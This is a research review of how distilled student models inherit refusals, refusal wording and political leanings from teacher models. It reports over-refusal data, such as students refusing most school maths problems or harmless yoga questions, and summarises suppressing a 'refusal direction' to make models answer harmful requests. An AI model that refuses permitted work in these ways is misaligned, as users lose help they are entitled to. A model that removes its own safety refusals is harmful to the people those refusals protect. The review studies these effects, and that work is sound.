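| Harmless training data | Refused: ordinary chat requests | Refused: school maths | Refused: harmless requests that sound harmful | Did not refuse: harmful requests |
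|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca rows | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 248 matched requests | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |

The matched requests had to be close to the originals. When the researchers used looser rewrites, the refusal rate on ordinary chat requests went back up from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

Refusing 96% of school maths problems is much worse than anything Bianchi and colleagues saw, though they used a similar amount of Alpaca data and far more than 248 refusals. The weight that Xue and colleagues gave to refusals may explain some of the difference. They also counted refusals by searching for keywords, which can miscount them. The size of the problem in the Alpaca condition may therefore be specific to this set-up. The advantage of matched examples is more convincing because it also appeared with a Qwen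 model and two other training methods.

### Stock refusals and explanations

A typical ChatGPT refusal contains an apology and then an explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* separated the two. It took 256 of the safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, had another model rewrite the answers in several forms, and mixed each version with the same 1,024 Alpaca rows. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, after training on each mixture, complied with requests from two harmful test sets and from two harmless test sets whose requests sound harmful.

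| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful requests: AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct | Harmless requests: XSTest / OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 2% / 4% | 60% / 54% |
| Explanation only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

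All five students declined nearly all the harmful requests, but those trained on explanations answered many more of the harmless ones. The other three base models showed the same pattern. Length doesn't explain the difference, because explanations cut to one sentence were about as short as the stock refusals, and the student trained on them complied with 74% of the XSTest requests. Training on explanations may make students slightly less safe, since Mistral's compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 8% when the explanations named the act. GPT-5.1, as a second judge, put the higher figure at only 1%.

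A student trained on stock refusals was almost certain of the first token of its answer to a harmful request. Its entropy there was 0.04, compared with 1.11 for the student trained only on explanations. It was also much more certain than the other student when a harmless request sounded harmful. The researchers removed words from 79 XSTest requests to see which word most affected the first token. For the student trained on refusals with explanations, it was a risky-looking word in 48 requests and an uninformative one in 24. For the student trained only on explanations, it was a word that carried the request's meaning in 78.

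Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation also cut Llama's compliance with XSTest, from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Because the phrase was always the same, the student may have learned to start with it whenever a request looked dangerous, and then continued with a warning. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55% in Llama but made almost no difference in Gemma.

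The test for false refusals counted any answer containing a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model went on to help. One student apologised that as an AI it couldn't physically shoot a football, then gave tips on shooting, and the researchers counted this as a refusal. Some of the gap between the students may therefore come from inherited wording rather than from withholding help. Disclaimers can't explain the whole gap, because the reply "Thank you for asking!" doesn't contain one.

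The form of the answer also changes the effect of adding more safety examples. As the number of examples rose from 256 to 2,048, Llama's compliance with XSTest fell from 48% to 16% when the answers were bare refusals, but only from 71% to 70% when they were explanations. Qwen's compliance fell from 65% to 54% with explanations. The rise in false refusals that Bianchi and colleagues found may be due in large part to the way ChatGPT words its refusals. Most answers in their safety data were a stock refusal followed by an explanation, the form with the lowest XSTest compliance in the table.

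A developer who wants explanations can ask the teacher for them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instructs a chat model to analyse how and why a request is harmful, and trains a base model on its answers. These vary more in wording than standard refusals, but the paper notes that the teacher may still give its usual refusal.

### False refusals without refusals in the data

Lu and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They trained base models on 20,000 Alpaca rows and up to 1,000 toxic prompts with harmful answers, and penalised the student for reproducing those answers. One version of the penalty was

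$$-\log\bigl(1-\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the harmful answer to the prompt $x$. The penalty grows as the harmful answer becomes more probable. A second version also penalised tokens with similar meanings. It was very efficient: with 100 toxic prompts, LLaMA 7B gave 5 harmful answers to 518 test prompts, compared with 80 for a student trained on 100 of ChatGPT's safe answers.

Even so, these students refused more of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest as training made them safer. At the same level of safety, they refused harmless prompts about as often as students trained on ChatGPT's safe answers. Lu and colleagues concluded that refusals in the data are not the reason for false refusals, and that the training method makes little difference to the trade-off between safety and false refusals.

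The data probably did contain some refusals. Von Recum and colleagues found at least 120 in the full Alpaca dataset, so a random 20,000 rows would include about 46. The base models could also have learned to refuse from their pretraining text. If the penalty makes a harmful answer less likely, other responses must become more likely, and an apology is an obvious candidate. The toxic prompts also contain the same alarming words and harmless cues as when they are paired with refusals. A student can therefore learn to avoid its normal way of answering whenever those cues appear, even if the safety examples never show it a refusal.

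This makes the experiment good evidence that false refusals don't require refusals in the safety examples, but it doesn't show that adding refusals is harmless. *Refuse without Refusal* kept the requests the same and changed only the answers, and compliance with harmless requests varied widely among students that were about equally safe. That result is hard to reconcile with a single curve for all training methods. Lu and colleagues compared penalties with ordinary safe answers, mostly refusals, and did not train on explanations alone, so their curve may hold only for the methods they tried.

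Studies disagree on whether harmless examples can fix the problem. Lu and colleagues added 3,335 harmless requests that contained the same toxic words as their harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. The students became less safe, and when the researchers increased the penalty to compensate, the students gave some answers in languages other than English. Xue and colleagues needed only 248 harmless requests, and their students kept most of their safety.

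A student learns different things from the two sets of requests, which may explain the results. Lu and colleagues kept the alarming word and changed its context, so their examples made the student less likely to refuse because of that word. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part and kept the context, so their examples made the student less likely to refuse because of harmless cues but didn't change how it responded to alarming words. That would fit their results, in which the student nearly stopped refusing school maths but still refused 59% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Such a student might help with the filing cabinet but still refuse to kill a Linux process.

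## Copied wording or copied judgement

A student that helps with the filing cabinet but refuses to kill the Linux process sorts requests by some rule. The teacher's rule came from guidelines, rankings and a reward model that the student never saw. Training pushes the student's rule to match the teacher's on the requests in the dataset. The two rules can still differ on other requests, and a developer who relies on inherited safety needs to know by how much.

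### Two hypotheses

Write $R$ for the set of all answers that refuse. If $y$ is one such answer to a request $x$, the student's probability of giving it has two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(R \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x, R)$$

The first factor is the probability that the student refuses, and the second is the probability that it uses these words if it refuses. Training on a teacher's refusals raises both.

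If the wording hypothesis is right, the student copies the second factor generally, but copies the first only for requests that share surface features (words, grammar, subject) with requests the teacher refused. If the judgement hypothesis is right, the student also copies the first factor for requests without those features, because it has learned the distinction behind the teacher's refusals. The hypotheses predict different results on four kinds of test request.

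| Test request | Wording only | Judgement too |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request from the data, rephrased | Refusals become rarer as the phrasing moves away from the data | Refusals stay about as common as the teacher's |
| A harmless request that sounds harmful | The student refuses many that the teacher answers | The student refuses only what the teacher refuses |
| A harmful request in another language | The student mostly helps | The student refuses, if it understands the language |
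| A kind of harm missing from the data | The student mostly helps | The student refuses where the teacher would |

A student's refusals should always be compared with its teacher's. ChatGPT refused some harmless requests, so a student trained on its answers that also refuses them may have accurately copied a poor judgement.

Some earlier results favour the wording hypothesis. Bianchi and colleagues found that students trained on questions complied more often when the harmful request was phrased as an instruction, and harmless cues can become refusal triggers. But *Refuse without Refusal* found that a student trained only on explanations responded to the words that carried a request's meaning. Whether students copy wording or judgement may therefore depend on what the teacher's refusals look like.

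### Style and ability in 2023

The idea that student models copy the surface of their teachers' answers comes largely from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

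Results on benchmarks were much worse. The published version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, before training on the broad mixture of ChatGPT's answers and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31%.

The student copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT to the same prompt contained a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the untrained model's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the student's. The crowd workers had apparently mistaken confident, well-organised answers for correct ones.

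Ability did transfer when the training data resembled the test. About 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions raised the same LLaMA's score from 20% to 27%. Deciding which requests to refuse may be more like writing lists or more like knowing facts. If it is like writing lists, a student should learn the teacher's judgement on all kinds of request from general data, but if it is like knowing facts, only on the kinds that the data covers well.

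Gudibande and colleagues also tested the students' safety on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for a model to continue, and found that the continuations became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT data grew. They concluded that the students had inherited ChatGPT's safety guidelines and learned to abstain as it did. They had called imitation "a false promise" outright in the 2023 abstract, but acknowledged in the 2024 abstract that it can help models follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs.

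An average toxicity score can't distinguish the two hypotheses, though. It falls if the student recognises a nasty opening and declines to continue it, but also if the student copies ChatGPT's polite tone in everything it writes. In a heading, the paper describes what the student inherited as the teacher's "safety and toxicity style".

### Refusal phrases by model

A year later, *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sent 510 toxic prompts to nine models and counted the phrases that opened their refusals. The table lists the two most common phrases for five of the models, with the share of all 510 answers that began with each.

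| Model | Most common opening | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | "I'm sorry" (52%) | "I cannot" or "I can't" (16%) |
| Vicuna-7B | "I'm sorry" (50%) | "As an AI language model" (24%) |
| Vicuna-13B | "I'm sorry" (59%) | "As an AI language model" (21%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | "I apologize" (58%) | "I'm sorry" (33%) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | "I cannot" (60%) | "I'm happy to", then "However" (8%) |

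Vicuna learned from conversations that people had with ChatGPT by early 2023, and its refusals still use ChatGPT's wording from that time, such as "As an AI language model". That phrase was not among GPT-3.5's three most common openings in the 2024 test, presumably because OpenAI had changed the model by then.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into plain refusals, refusals with some constructive advice, answers that began by refusing and then helped, and answers that simply helped. The third kind has the wording of a refusal without the decision. Vicuna-7B gave 52 of these and GPT-3.5 gave 12, which fits the wording hypothesis, but Llama 3 70B, which is not a student of ChatGPT, gave 45. The fault may therefore be common in models with weaker safety training, whatever the source of their refusals.

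Vicuna-7B refused 84.7% of the prompts overall and GPT-3.5 refused 93.7%. The paper gives only totals, so it isn't clear how often the two models refused the same prompts. That overlap would be much better evidence than the totals of whether Vicuna copied GPT-3.5's judgement.

### Fifty answers from Claude

The same researchers then trained three students on answers from Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest refusal rate of the nine models. They trained each student on only 50 answers, repeated 50 times. They chose only prompts that both Claude and the student had handled safely before, so that the training would not simply correct the student's mistakes.

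For comparison, they also trained each student on 50 of its own refusals, all reworded to begin the same way. The table shows how Vicuna-7B then answered the 510 prompts.

| Further training | Refused | Began by refusing, then helped | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 432 | 52 | 26 |
| Own refusals, opening "I'm sorry" | 451 | 30 | 29 |
| Own refusals, opening "As an AI language model" | 442 | 36 | 32 |
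| Own refusals, opening "I apologize" | 451 | 37 | 22 |
| Claude's answers | 474 | 20 | 16 |

After training on Claude's answers, Vicuna refused at least 42 prompts that it had not refused before. Given how the researchers chose the prompts, none of these can have been in its training data, which supports the judgement hypothesis. The other two students also improved, Vicuna-13B from 87.7% to 92.9% and Llama 3 8B Instruct from 85.5% to 92.8%.

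The comparison runs weaken the case for copied judgement. Vicuna-7B gained 19 refusals when it trained on its own reworded answers, which contained only its own judgement. When it trained on Claude's answers, most of the gain came from prompts where it had previously started to refuse and then helped. The number of such answers fell by 32, as the student now refused to the end. The number of prompts it simply helped with fell by only 10, from 26 to 16. Copied judgement is most needed to explain this smaller drop, but ten prompts in a single training run is little evidence.

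The students may also have become more likely to refuse in general. The researchers tested no harmless prompts, so a student that refused more requests of every kind would have scored just as well. They concluded that uniform refusal phrases make a model safer, but in *Refuse without Refusal*, students trained on uniform stock refusals also refused many harmless requests. The researchers also left out another of the four tests by using only English prompts.

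### Decisions that hang on the first sentence

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A student of such a model learns to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer. If the teacher's judgement appears anywhere in its text, it should appear in the reasoning.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) studies two students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from R1. R1's safety training used a reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek documents no such training for the students, so if they refuse, the most likely reason is that they were trained on R1's text.

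The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each one, they had the model write five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific help. Answers that followed the same chain of thought mostly agreed with one another, even when answers to the same prompt varied widely, so the reasoning text did affect the answers.

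The researchers took 32 prompts on which the outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, and tested where in the chain it was settled. They cut each chain after the first sentence, after the second and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In the Llama student, the outcome was usually settled early, in many cases after a single sentence.

One of these prompts asked for a lesson in identity theft with stolen credit cards. The table shows average scores over 15 continuations of each of five opening sentences, all of which came from the Llama student.

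| Opening sentence, shortened | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "I came across this really concerning question" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

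All five openings describe the same crime. They differ mainly in whether the student treats the request as coming from another person or as a puzzle of its own. A considered judgement about identity theft shouldn't depend on that. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitating a teacher's reasoning may produce "the form of deliberation without its full function".

The researchers selected these prompts because the outcome varied so much from one attempt to the next, and on such prompts the student's choice of first sentence is close to random. This counts against the possibility that the student makes its judgement when it picks that sentence, and that the sentence only reflects the result. The experiment provides little evidence about prompts that the student always refuses, where its choice of first sentence may be quite reliable.

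The Qwen student's similar scores suggest that both students learned the pattern from R1, but the researchers didn't test R1 itself or a student of another teacher. Qi and colleagues found that base models with no safety training also tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Perhaps most language models would turn cautious after "someone is asking me".

For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had deliberately trained to reason about safety rules. Its outcomes settled more gradually over the chain of thought. It is also more than twice as large as the Llama student, so the difference may not come from the training method.

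### The 2026 figure of 32% for moral questions

A more recent result looks like a clear case of inherited overcaution. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models and found that distilled students refused 32.00% of benign moral questions, against 0.52% for the ordinary models. The students were four of DeepSeek's R1 models, including the two that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied.

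The questions came from a benchmark called ETHICS. Each model read 1,000 scenarios, each one or two sentences long, and had to answer "wrong" or "not wrong" to each. In one, the narrator tells a scared little brother that going to the dentist will hurt. A cautious teacher model would have no reason to refuse this question.

The 32.00% averages students whose scores range from 15.7% to 49.8%. The 0.52% averages five ordinary models, one of which has no distilled counterpart in the study. Leaving that model out raises the figure only to 0.65%, so the two groups did score very differently.

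It is less clear what the score measures, because the paper doesn't define a refusal for this task. It may count any reply without a verdict as a refusal. Another reasoning model in the study, s1.1-1.5B, was scored as refusing 100% of the questions when the prompt contained only instructions, and 0% when it included five worked examples. That looks more like a failure to follow the answer format than moral caution.

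Worked examples had the opposite effect on the R1 students, raising their average from 32% to about 57%. On scenarios several paragraphs long, their average was 73.7%. Worked examples and longer scenarios both lengthen the prompt, so the students may have scored low on short prompts because their replies ran on without reaching a verdict, but the paper doesn't show the replies.

Kini and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to ignore human morality. A student with good judgement should refuse these more often than the plain questions, because the instruction itself is objectionable. The R1 students refused them about 21% of the time on average, less often than they refused the plain questions.

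When the students did give a verdict, it was about as accurate as before. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 59.1% to 52.5%, but the four ordinary models with a distilled counterpart averaged 53.4%. One of those four got only 26% of these two-way verdicts right, which is worse than guessing and another reason to be careful with the scoring.

On other tests, the R1 students were less cautious than the ordinary models. By the study's measure, the ordinary models handled about 80% of harmful prompts safely and the students 20%. The ordinary models declined 25% of questions about news from after their training data ended, where declining is sensible, and the students declined 8%. If R1 had passed on a general tendency to refuse, it should have appeared in these tests too.

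The drop from 80% to 20% doesn't show that distillation removed safety behaviour either, because at least two of the students did not start from the ordinary models they were compared with. DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter student on Llama-3.1-8B, but the study compared it with the safety-trained Instruct version. The 7-billion-parameter student was built on a mathematics model. These starting models may never have had the refusals that the students seem to have lost. The study also didn't test the teacher, R1, so it can't show whether the students match it.

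The students had learned something from R1. The smallest solved 82.8% of MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, while an ordinary model of the same size solved 49.8%. Gudibande and colleagues found a similar result with Natural Questions, where students gained ability in the areas their training data covered.

### The refusal direction

Researchers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether a student has judged a request or reacted to a cue, so some look inside the model. At each layer, a model represents each token it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A direction is a fixed pattern in these numbers that can be present more or less strongly.

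Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations just after the instruction ended, where the model is about to answer. The candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

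$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. The researchers kept the one that most affected refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least, and called it the refusal direction.

In tests on new requests, suppressing the pattern made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, would no longer list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

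The yoga answer shows why reading a student's refusals may not reveal what caused them. Gemma gave a reason based on harm, but it refused because the researchers had changed its activations. Similarly, a student that explains why a request is dangerous may not have assessed the danger. It may have begun to refuse for some other reason and then written the sort of explanation that usually follows a refusal.

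The method also doesn't easily separate harm from refusal. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect either. Telling them apart requires cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, 2025) as showing that a model can represent the two separately.

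A third possibility, besides copied wording and copied judgement, is that the student uses judgement it acquired in pretraining. A base model is trained on a great deal of text about crime, poison and fraud, and it may already represent some requests as harmful before it is trained on any refusals. Training on the teacher's answers might then only connect refusing to those representations. This would help explain why a few hundred refusals are enough to change a student so much, since that seems too few to teach a model what harm is.

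This is harder to check in students of reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for refusal directions in four reasoning models. Suppressing those directions reduced refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. Refusal in these models seems to be more entangled with other abilities.

### Refusals of requests outside the data

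The best argument that judgement transfers is that students refuse requests they never saw in training. This happened with the 42 prompts in the Claude experiment, and the LLaMA models of Bianchi and colleagues became much safer on new malicious instructions after a few hundred safety examples. A student that had only memorised which requests to refuse couldn't do this, so the most extreme form of the wording hypothesis is wrong.

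A weaker version of the copied-wording explanation is still possible, because new requests can be of the same kind as those in the training data. The 510 prompts in the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues fall into six categories, and the researchers drew the 50 training prompts from the same collection. A student could therefore do well by relying on shared vocabulary. Results were uneven when the kind of harm changed. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, LLaMA almost never followed malicious instructions after training on 100 safety examples, but it still wrote a good deal of hateful content.

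It is also unclear whose judgement the student is using. ChatGPT and Claude treat burglary and bomb-making as harmful, as does most of the text on the web. A student that refuses to help with burglary would therefore behave the same way whether it had copied its teacher's position or applied what it knew from pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from test sets of flagrantly harmful requests, which can't distinguish these two explanations. The useful test cases are requests that sensible teachers handle differently.

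### An experiment that could separate the hypotheses

A researcher could create that disagreement on purpose by giving one capable model two different policies, so that it serves as two teachers. The first teacher would refuse requests that could injure the user, and the second would refuse requests that could injure other people. Both would answer the same training requests and use the same stock phrases when they refuse. The researcher would then train one student on each teacher's answers, starting both students from the same base model.

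The training requests might cover medicines and burglary but not climbing without ropes or spying on a neighbour. The test set would include those missing subjects, rephrased training requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and translations. Both teachers would also answer the test set.

Only the requests on which the teachers disagree count towards the result. Call this set $D$, and let $T_i(x)$ and $S_i(x)$ be 1 if teacher $i$ and its student refuse request $x$, and 0 if they don't. The students' average agreement with their own teachers is

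$$A = \frac{1}{2|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[S_1(x) = T_1(x)] + \mathbf{1}[S_2(x) = T_2(x)] \Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the two students always make the same decision, exactly one of them agrees with its teacher on each request, and $A$ is 50%. This would happen if both refused everything, and also if both relied on the same idea of harm from pretraining. Only a difference that follows the teachers can push $A$ above 50%.

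If the students scored high on rephrased requests but near 50% on climbing and spying, which are missing from the data, that would mean they had learned their teachers' decisions only for the subjects in the data. A high score on the missing subjects would be good evidence that they had learned the principle. The researcher could then train two more students on the same decisions, with explanations in place of the stock phrases. If $A$ rose on the missing subjects, that would mean the wording of a refusal affects how much of the teacher's judgement a student learns from it.

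## Opinions, political leanings and mistaken identity

Teacher models' answers differ more on immigration or the status of Taiwan than on burglary, so a student's answers on the first two subjects can be better evidence of which teacher it learned from. But opinions are harder to find in a dataset than refusals, because an answer can favor one side without stating a position.

### Opinions in answers that take no side

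In an invented example, a developer collects a teacher model's answers to several hundred requests about rent control. No answer says that rent control is a bad policy. Most introduce it as an intervention in the housing market, whereas a tenants' group might start with people losing their homes. The answers typically list three arguments against rent control and one in favour. When asked for a leaflet supporting it, the teacher adds a reminder to consider other views, but it adds no reminder when asked for a leaflet opposing it. It also declines to judge politicians on one side of the debate but readily judges those on the other.

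A student trained on all of the teacher's answers would learn its usual framing and balance of arguments, and its habit of dodging certain questions, even though each answer could seem fair on its own and a text search would find nothing to delete.

Hartford complained of this kind of bias in ChatGPT's student models. He described ChatGPT as following American popular culture and law, with "a liberal and progressive political bias", but he didn't measure the bias.

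Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure a model's values by asking it $n$ questions on a topic and sampling $k$ answers to each. For each stance $s$, which can be support, neutral or oppose, the model's score is the average

$$V_s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_s(a_{ij})$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the model's answer number $j$ to question $i$, and $p_s(a_{ij})$ is the probability, according to a judge, that this answer takes the stance. The result is three numbers that add up to 1. A dodged question would normally count as neutral, so a model that dodges only the questions awkward for one side could look more balanced than it is.

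### Surveys, political tests and free answers

Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model with thousands of people who have answered the same questions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They measured the probability that each model gave to each option's letter, rather than having the model write an answer. They left out the option to refuse, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compared them with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

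For a question with $N$ ordered options, the similarity between two sets of answers $D_1$ and $D_2$ is

$$1 - \frac{W(D_1, D_2)}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one set into the other. Suppose half the public answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks "a fair amount" is half a step away on average and scores 0.83. A model that always picks "not at all", at the far end, is 2.5 steps away and scores 0.17.

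The format can produce an opinion that the model would not have given a user. Even models whose developers had encouraged them not to take sides chose the refusal option as rarely as 1–2% of the time. The same models might have avoided far more questions in conversation, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether leanings measured this way appear in ordinary use.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, such as the Political Compass Test, and ran each test ten times per model. He wrapped every question in randomly chosen wording that pushed the model to pick one of the allowed answers, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to match each response to an answer. If a response was invalid, for instance because the model denied having political preferences, he tried again, up to ten times. A model that usually dodges a question could therefore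 be scored on the one attempt where it answered.

GPT-4's responses were invalid 33% of the time, and the average for chat models was 11%. When Rozado dropped the wording that asked for a choice and allowed longer and less random answers, the average rose to 20%. The leanings of the models that did answer hardly changed.

Röttger and colleagues had argued that such tests are invalid for language models, partly because answers shift with the wording and partly because the tests force models to choose from set answers. Rozado replied that the scores were fairly consistent, typically varying by about 8% between repeats despite changes in wording. He conceded that the objection to forced choice was stronger. A model with moderate views and one that gives contradictory answers can also get the same score near the centre.

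Open-ended questions avoid the forced choice. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and then rated how positive each description was. This can pick up framing and emphasis that a multiple-choice test would miss. But a person or another model has to judge the text, and a model used as a judge may have its own leanings.

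### Leanings in tuned models and base models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The instruction-trained OpenAI models' answers were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with text-davinci-003, which later wrote Alpaca's training data.

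| Political group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched every group worse than the base model did, and its match with conservatives worsened most. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, while people in any group disagree with one another. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of President Biden. Its answers about religion were closer to those of conservatives, so it wasn't liberal on everything.

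Alpaca's teacher therefore had measurable opinions, and its answers were more uniform than those of any group of people. But Santurkar and colleagues didn't test any student models, so their results don't show whether Alpaca inherited these opinions.

Rozado found that most of the tests placed most chat models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which rated most of them moderate. He also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored close to the centre.

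This is weak evidence that fine-tuning creates the lean, because the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. About 42% of their responses were invalid, and Rozado agreed with only 56% of the automatic readings in a sample he checked himself. He called the result inconclusive. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on orientation tests, but three other methods showed a very mild left-leaning bias in them.

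Rozado suggested that ChatGPT's preferences might have "percolated" to other models through training data it had written. But he added that it would be surprising if all 24 models had used such data, or enough of it to determine their political leanings, and that the suggestion can't explain how ChatGPT itself came to lean left.

His own fine-tuning experiment shows that a modest amount of text can shift a model's political leaning. He moved GPT-3.5 Turbo to the right with about 32,000 passages (6.8 million tokens) from conservative magazines and books and from answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written on instruction. A similar left-wing dataset moved it to the left. The tests placed GPT-3.5 Turbo itself left of centre, but it still wrote right-leaning answers when instructed to. A student learns from the answers its teacher actually wrote, which need not match the opinions the teacher gives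 by default.

### Annotators, company policy and pretraining text

A model's opinions could also come from the contractors who rate its answers. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the contractors described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. Almost none of the contractors were over 65, and the tuned models represented that age group poorly. However, the base models also represented it poorly, and no contractor had rated them. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so training on human feedback doesn't always produce OpenAI's pattern. OpenAI hadn't published who rated its commercial models, so those contractors may have been different people from the ones in the InstructGPT paper.

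Company policy could also give models from one developer a common outlook. Buyl and colleagues found that models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West differed in how favourably they described political figures, and that American models differed from one another on progressive values. Developers in different regions also use different training text, so this correlation doesn't show that policy caused the differences. OpenAI's published guideline told its reviewers to avoid taking positions on controversial topics, which by itself would produce neutral answers. Rozado thought a political lean could be an unintended side effect of instructions or cultural norms that aren't explicitly political.

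Pretraining text is harder to rule out as the source of a political lean. A base model may have absorbed a lean from the web that is not visible until fine-tuning teaches the model to answer coherently. This could happen even if the fine-tuning data were neutral.

The political mix of web text is also changing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the instructions that 3,668 news sites give to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Of the politically neutral outlets, 58% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large public pretraining dataset, the share of hyperpartisan right-wing material grew by 29% and that of hyperpartisan left-wing material by 19%. If models simply followed their pretraining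 text, newer ones should have become more partisan and perhaps moved slightly to the right, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't train or test models to check this. Most of the blocking came after August 2023, too late to explain much about the models that Rozado tested that winter.

### How quickly fine-tuning changes opinions

Bhatia and colleagues tested models at regular intervals during fine-tuning. They trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on either WildChat or Alpaca. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat's real conversations. In each test, the models wrote five free-form answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o judged the stances, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 100.

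The models' stances changed early in training. On immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 when it trained on WildChat, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, neutral answers hardly increased, but the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the training data, where 72.3% of WildChat's rows on similar topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

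Neither dataset's builders set out to teach political values. WildChat's neutral profile also fits OpenAI's instructions to its reviewers on controversial topics. A student trained on neutral answers may learn to avoid taking sides. Whether that means it has no political opinions or has adopted OpenAI's policy is partly a matter of definition.

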